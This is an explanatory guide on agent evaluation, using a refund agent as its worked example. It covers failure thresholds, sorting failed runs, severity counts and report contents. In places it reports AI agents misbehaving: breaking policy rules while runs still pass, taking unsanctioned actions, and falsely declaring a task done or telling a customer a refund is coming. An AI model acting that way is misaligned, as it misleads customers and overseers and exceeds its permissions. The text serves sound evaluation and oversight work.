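For permanent deletions, monitoring adds evidence too slowly. A year of 1,000 correct deletions shows only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which is 30 times the limit. With the 30-day delay before erasure, 332 correct deletions, about four months' work, would be enough. An update to the model during those months would restart the count.

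## Justifying the threshold and reporting it with the failures observed

Suppose the shop chose the plan that allows two failures in 124 refund runs, and the agent failed exactly twice. It passed narrowly: the upper bound on its failure rate is 4.99%, and the limit is 5%. Before the managers let it issue refunds, they should find out what happened in those two runs and be able to explain to an outsider why 5% was the right limit.

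### Sorting the failed runs

Somebody should read the transcript of every failed run and answer six questions about it.

| Question | What the answer is for |
|---|---|
| What went wrong? | Grouping failures of the same type |
| Which step went wrong first? | Finding where a repair would help |
| How much harm would it have done? | Choosing which limit it counts against |
| Who would have noticed, and when? | Estimating the chance of a timely reversal |
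| Could the shop have undone it, and at what cost? | Checking the loss estimate |
| Was the agent, the task or the grader at fault? | Deciding whether it counts at all |

The first wrong step often comes before the one that does the damage. Suppose the agent searches for a customer by name, finds two people called Maria Lopez, picks the wrong one and does everything else correctly. The agent sends the money at the last step, but the shop could prevent the mistake by making it search by order number.

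It can be hard to tell whether the agent is to blame for a failure. Anthropic suggests that a task is good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a run, so the shop should have two people sort the failures separately. Anthropic also reports that METR found tasks in its own test that told agents to reach a certain score but required them to exceed it to pass. Claude models that followed the instructions lost marks, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing to book a flight because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. If the shop's agent did the same with a refund, the managers would have to decide whether to blame the agent or rewrite the policy.

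A failed run also doesn't always mean that the agent broke a rule. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) describes a τ-bench run that counted as faulty because the agent called a tool that did not exist, although it followed all the airline's rules. It is more dangerous when an agent breaks a rule and the run still passes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled runs from τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench, because the benchmark's own checks did not cover every policy rule. The new labels showed at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash. Some of those runs may have failed the ordinary checks too, so the figure doesn't show how many violations those checks missed. The new labels matched a human's on 27 of 30 runs, so they could plausibly disagree with a human's on as many as 24% of runs.

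The shop should therefore read some of its successful runs as well. How many depends on how narrowly the agent passed. Here, a single mistake hidden among the 122 successes would be a third failure, which would raise the bound to 6.1% and make the agent fail the test. The shop could easily miss that mistake if it read only 30 of them. Reading all 122 takes about ten hours at five minutes each, which is worth it for a result this close.

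### Different actions behind the same verdict

Two failures of the same task can do very different amounts of harm. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated hospital record system with 50 tasks, such as ordering a lab test or referring a patient to a specialist. They ran two small open models five times on each task at each of two temperatures, with identical inputs, and compared the orders the models placed as well as the verdicts.

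Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7 varied the most. On all 43 tasks where it placed an order in at least one run, its orders differed between runs. On 26 of these, it placed an order in some runs but not in others. On 28, it changed a medical code, a recorded value, a medication or a dose. Yet on 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs received the same verdict.

That verdict was nearly always a failure. Across both models and both temperatures, the orders differed while the verdict stayed the same in 38 cases. In 36 of them, the agent failed every time, and in the other two the orders differed only in the label for the same procedure. So the study does not show that an agent can pass every run while doing something medically different each time. Bellibatlu and colleagues also warn that their rates do not generalise, since both models had fewer than ten billion parameters and ran in a compressed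 form.

Many of the failures would have been hard to notice, because the agent declared itself finished in 61 of the 72 runs with a missing order on the 26 tasks. Agents also sent orders to an address that the real record software would reject, and the test contributed to this by reporting those orders as successful.

The shop should save the amount and recipient of every refund along with the verdict, because the score doesn't show how serious the failures were. An agent that fails the lamp task five times by paying nothing is an annoyance, but it gets the same score as one that pays nothing four times and $4,000 once.

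Running each task more times can only raise the share of tasks on which actions ever differ. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report how often two runs of the same task differ, which was 78% for Llama at the higher temperature. This figure is easier to compare with results from tests that used a different number of runs.

### Why severe failures need their own count

Suppose the agent refunded the wrong amount in one of its two failures, and in the other got stuck in a loop and paid out $30,000. It would still pass, with two failures in 124. But if it made the second mistake once in every 124 refunds, it would cost the shop an average of about $240 per refund to save $2.

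The break-even limit for such a failure is $2/$30,000, or one in 15,000 runs. An agent within that limit would have less than a 1% chance of failing this way even once in 124 runs. One severe failure in those runs is therefore enough to reject the agent, whatever its overall failure rate.

If the agent has no severe failures in 124 runs, that does not show that it meets the limit. The upper bound on its severe failure rate is 2.4%, about 360 times the limit. Showing that it meets the limit would take about 45,000 runs without a severe failure. The shop should still report the 2.4% bound and prevent the failure in another way, for example with software that blocks a second refund on the same order and stops the agent after 30 refunds in a day.

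Kaur shows that the meaning of a single failure depends on the failure rate being tested. Suppose a 520-prompt test has to distinguish a harm rate from half that rate. If the harm rate is below about 0.13%, one harmful response is stronger evidence for the higher rate than a clean result is for the lower one. At a harm rate of 1%, the clean result is stronger evidence, and a single harmful response counts in the model's favor, because a model with that rate would have produced about five. In the same way, one wrong amount in 124 refunds would be reassuring, but a single runaway payout disqualifies the agent.

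Sorting failures by the rule they break helps separate the two. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check whole τ-bench conversations for four kinds of violation.

| Rule | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|
| No unauthorised changes | Cancelling, deleting or changing something the customer did not request or confirm |
| Correct amounts | Refunding more than the customer paid, or charging or crediting the wrong sum |
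| Identity checks | Opening an account on the strength of a name alone, or skipping a security question |
| No bending of policy | Making an exception because of an emotional appeal, a false claim of authority or a threat to complain |

Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model, and the newest models broke the rules least often. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and severe ones were rare. An agent that refuses a cancellation the policy forbids has not broken a rule, even if the customer is angry.

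The severity labels are inconsistent, though. The judging model's instructions define a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high", such as for the exposure of personal data, but the researchers' formula for harm counts scores up to 8 as only medium. The shop can avoid this confusion by defining severity in terms of dollars and permanent losses, for example "any failure that costs anyone more than $1,000 or that nobody can undo".

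A report should also count failed runs and individual actions separately. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs of one test, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Such actions therefore occurred in 8% of runs (10/122), but dividing 19 by 122 gives 0.16 actions per run, which readers could mistake for a 16% failure rate. Confidence bounds should be based on runs, since actions within one run often share a cause, while estimates of harm should be based on actions. If the shop's agent pays the same refund forty times in one run, the report should count one failed run and forty payments to recover.

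### Failure types nobody has seen yet

A type of failure that occurs in 1% of runs has only a 45% chance of appearing at least once in 59 runs and a 71% chance in 124.

The failures already seen give some idea of how many types are still missing. Suppose the shop has collected 12 failures and sorted them by type, and three of them are each the only one of their type. If the shop set aside each failure in turn, the remaining 11 would include another of the same type in nine of the 12 cases. In the other three, the failure set aside would be of a new type. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is therefore roughly 3/12, or 25%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

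Dividing 3 by the number of runs instead of the number of failures gives the chance that the next run will bring a new type of failure. If the 12 failures came from 600 runs, that chance is 3/600, or 0.5%. This is small compared with the 5% limit for refunds, but it would be alarming if the new type might be as harmful as a wrong deletion, for which the limit is 0.01%.

The estimate is rough with so few failures, and it depends on how finely the shop sorts them. If the shop counts all wrong amounts as one type, few failures will be the only one of their type, but if it counts each cause as its own type, most will be. In the 124-run test, the two failures were of different types, so the formula gives a 100% chance that the next failure will be of a new type. That number shouldn't be taken literally, but the shop should expect new types of failure. After a test with no failures, the estimate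 is zero, which shouldn't reassure the shop either.

More runs will not reveal failures that the tasks never give the agent a chance to make. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes measuring the share of a policy's rules that at least a given number of tasks challenge. For example, an airline's policy may let customers change passengers' details but not the number of passengers. A task challenges that rule if the customer asks to remove someone from a booking. If the shop's refund policy has 20 rules and its test tasks challenge only 12, the test provides almost no evidence about the other eight. The shop should write extra tasks for those eight and report the results separately, because the extra tasks don't represent the ordinary mix of requests.

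### Writing down the limit before the runs

Suppose the agent had failed three times instead of twice, giving a bound of 6.1%. Managers who wanted to launch might lower their estimate of the average cost of a wrong refund from $40 to $32. The limit would then be 2/32, or 6.25%, and the agent would pass. Nobody could say that $32 was unreasonable, so the managers should write down the limit and the reasons for it before the first run.

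One page is enough, and it should give the limit, the figures behind it and the source of each figure. For refunds, the figures are the $2 saving, the $40 average loss and the 95% chance of reversal. The page should also set the number of runs, the number of failures allowed, and what counts as a failure and as a severe failure. Kaur similarly points out that a developer can calculate before a safety test what a clean result would allow it to claim. Sending a dated copy to someone outside the project makes the page hard to change later.

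The page should name the person who approved the limit. That person should have to answer for the losses and should not be the manager whose project depends on the agent passing. The page should also state who bears the losses. The shop loses money when a refund is too large, and the customer loses money when one is too small or never arrives. The customer's loss lasts until somebody corrects the error, which may never happen if the customer does not complain.

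Finally, the managers should work out what they would do if the limit were half or twice as high.

| Limit | What would justify it | Verdict on 2 failures in 124 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | The shop reverses only 85% of wrong refunds | Fail (the shop would need 250 runs with no more than 2 failures) |
| 5% | The shop reverses 95% of them | Pass, with a bound of 4.99% |
| 10% | The shop reverses all of them | Pass (up to 6 failures would be acceptable) |

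A modest error in one estimate would be enough to halve the limit, and that would reverse the decision. Before launching, the managers should find out how many wrong refunds they actually reverse. For permanent deletions, halving or doubling the limit doesn't change the decision. The test would take about 60,000 clean runs at half the limit and 15,000 at twice the limit. The shop can't do either, so an employee will have to approve each deletion in both cases.

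### When a new type of failure appears

Some people reasonably object that a threshold fixed in advance cannot account for failures nobody imagined. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary office tasks that they cannot finish without breaking a rule. Its designers had predicted how agents would break the rules, but some violations happened in ways they had not predicted and had serious consequences.

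Suppose the shop's agent pays the correct refund but puts another customer's home address in the confirmation email. The database is correct, so the run passes. Even a carefully chosen limit on wrong refunds does not cover this mistake.

Defining severe failures by their consequences solves much of the problem. If the written page classes any failure nobody can undo as severe, it covers the leaked address, which nobody had thought of and a list of forbidden actions would have missed.

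If the definition still falls short, the managers should change it openly by keeping the original page and verdict, describing the failure that prompted the change, and dating the new version. They should then search all the old transcripts, including those of successful runs, for the same failure.

A stricter rule can apply to the existing runs, because it can only make a bad agent less likely to pass. A looser rule should apply only to new runs, because otherwise the shop could keep relaxing the threshold until the agent met it, which has the same effect as repeating the test until the agent passes. If the shop revises its rules after every test, the report should give the number of revisions so that readers can judge how far to trust the threshold.

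### What a report should contain

A reader should be able to work out from the report what the agent may do, how strong the evidence is, and what would make the result invalid. That requires:

- the exact agent, including the model version, harness, instructions and tools
- the failure limit, the reasons for it, the date, and the person who approved it
- where the tasks came from, how many there were, and how many runs the agent made of each
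- when the runs took place, and which runs the evaluators repeated or excluded
- the number of failures and the confidence bound, with a separate count and bound for severe failures
- a description of every failure, or of every type if there are many
- how the evaluators checked the grader and the successful runs
- all earlier attempts at the test, including failed ones
- the verdict at half and twice the limit
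- what the test did not cover, and which changes would require a new one

For the refund agent, this can fit on a page:

| Item | Refund agent, test of 1 to 31 August |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent gets fewer than 5% of refunds wrong (95% confidence) |
| Result | 2 failures in 124 runs (1.6%), upper bound 4.99%, pass |
| Severe failures | None in 124 runs, upper bound 2.4%. This does not show that the agent meets the limit of 1 in 15,000, so the payment software blocks second refunds and stops the agent after 30 refunds a day |
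| Agent | Model version of 12 July, instructions version 9, payment tool version 3 |
| Limit | The owner approved 5% on 20 July. Each refund saves $2, and a wrong one costs $40 on average. The shop bears the cost of overpayments, and customers that of underpayments nobody corrects |
| Runs | 124 requests drawn at random from last year's, one run each, four a day. No repeats, exclusions or earlier attempts |
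| Failure in run 31 | The agent refunded two lamps instead of one because it read the order total. An employee would notice at closing time and could recover the money |
| Failure in run 88 | The payment tool timed out. The agent told the customer that the refund was on its way and did not try again. Only the customer would notice |
| Checks | Two employees read all 124 transcripts, blamed the agent for both failures and found no others |
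| Other limits | Fail at 2.5%, pass at 10% |
| Not covered | Fraudulent customers, orders above $2,000, Christmas traffic |
| New test needed after | Any change to the model, harness, instructions, payment tool or refund policy |
| Decision | Launch, with an employee checking 50 refunds a week |

The entry for run 88 may be the most useful. The agent told the customer something false about a refund it never made, and a closing-time check would miss this because it covers only the refunds the agent did make. The shop could fix this with a program that compares promised refunds with payments. It would be best to add the program before the test, since it would change the agent's tools.

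### A reliability profile for financial firms

Financial firms may soon have a standard form for such reports. The September 2026 working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues) proposes a profile for each agent that a firm puts into use. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks. He and two of his co-authors are affiliated with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

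Each profile is a single claim that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. The boundary specifies how much the agent does without a person, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls that contain it. Actions fall into twelve classes, arranged mainly by how hard they are to undo. The profile also sets minimum results, called "floors", which the firm should choose before the runs. An agent that misses a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average.

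The evidence comes in three levels. At the first, the firm describes the agent from its own documents and settings without running anything. At the second, the firm tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor tests it. A firm can reach different levels for the four parts of the boundary, and the lowest of them is the headline level. Each entry also shows whether its information came from a measurement, a software setting, a document or somebody's word. If a policy limits the agent to reading data but its login also lets it write, the profile has to show the conflict.

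A profile expires after a set period, or sooner if something important changes. In the draft's two worked examples, that period is one month. A month would suit the shop's agent, whose model and tools might change several times a year.

The draft also includes a test that could settle the shop's doubts about reversals. Hsu and colleagues suggest adding harmless but incorrect proposals to the work people review and counting how many the reviewers catch. The shop could plant wrong refunds in the closing-time list. If the employee caught 19 out of 19, the shop could be 95% confident that the employee catches more than 85% of wrong refunds. The 2.5% limit would then look too strict, provided the shop also recovered the money.

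The draft does not require reasons for each floor, so a reader could learn that an agent had passed without learning why the pass mark was acceptable. Two firms could also report meeting the same floor with very different amounts of evidence. For example, one floor for a coding agent is that it attempts no catastrophic action during the test, and one firm could report meeting it after 20 clean runs and another after 300. Hsu and colleagues list the number of repetitions for agents that vary or can do serious harm among their open research questions. Until that question is answered, a firm that uses the profile should print the number of runs and the confidence bound beside every floor.
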